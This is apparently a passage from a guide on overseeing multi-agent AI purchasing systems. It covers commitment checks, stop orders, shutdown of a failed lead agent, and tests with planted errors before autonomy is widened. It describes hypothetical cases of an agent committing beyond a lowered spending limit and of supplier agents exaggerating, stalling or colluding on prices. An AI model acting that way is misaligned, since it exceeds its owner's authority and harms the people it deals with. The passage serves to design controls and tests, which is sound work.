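The riskiest moment is when two agents commit to a deal. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

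The firm can prevent this by having the guard check the current limit immediately before any commitment. Both agents should also restate the terms in a fixed format, using definitions that their owners share. Otherwise "delivery by Friday" might mean arrival at the firm to one agent and dispatch from the warehouse to the other. A 24-hour cooling-off period would give the firm time to cancel mistakes, but it would delay urgent orders, so the firm could agree on a shorter period for those.

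The stop order also becomes weaker. The manager can still freeze payments at once, but can't recall goods that a supplier has already shipped or make the supplier's agent stop negotiating with others. The agreement with suppliers should therefore specify who pays when a stop order interrupts a deal.

If the suppliers won't accept any shared rules, the firm should treat the setting as an open environment. Its agents could collect quotes through a fixed form, and a human would negotiate and place the orders. This gives up much of the benefit of automation, but the agents can no longer commit the firm to anything.

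### Tests before widening autonomy

The firm should test the whole group with simulated payments before it raises the $5,000 limit or removes an approval. It should decide before the test what counts as passing.

**Repeated runs.** The firm could give the group 100 past requests, ten times each, and compute the consistency score from the first section. Using too few runs per request makes the score too high. A group that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but would average 0.1 with ten runs per request and 0.33 with three.

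Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because a group that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent could still have a good average. The firm should likewise fail the group for any unauthorised payment. To be 95 percent confident that such payments occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, it would need about 3,000 independent runs without one.

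**A changed environment.** The firm then repeats the runs with one change at a time, such as a rearranged catalogue, a supplier that never replies or two tools that give contradictory prices. The firm should record whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. If suppliers' agents will take part, it should include simulated ones that exaggerate, stall or raise prices together. A joint test with the real agents would be better, because the firm can only guess how other companies have designed theirs.

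**A failed lead agent.** The tester shuts the lead down in the middle of a request. In a second run, the lead stays on but stops assigning work, and in a third it assigns the same request twice. Recursive shutdown may not work in the first case, because a lead that crashes can't send its workers a signal to stop, so each worker needs its own time limit. The group passes if no worker places an order after its limit expires, the simple program takes over routine orders, and nothing is bought twice.

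To test a stop order, the firm can reuse the test of control from the first section, with a freeze on all spending as the order. It should issue some freezes during busy periods and some in the seconds between approval and payment. The firm might require that no payment leave the account more than ten seconds after the order. It should also check that agents don't resume work until a human allows it.

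The human approver needs to be tested with planted errors, as the lead agent does, and Reid and colleagues recommend running this test under a normal workload. If the approver misses half of the errors, requiring approval for more orders will do little good.

A group that passes should gain autonomy in small steps. The firm might raise the limit to $6,000 for office supplies alone and let the change expire after a month unless the manager renews it. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it replaces a model, even with a more capable one. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.
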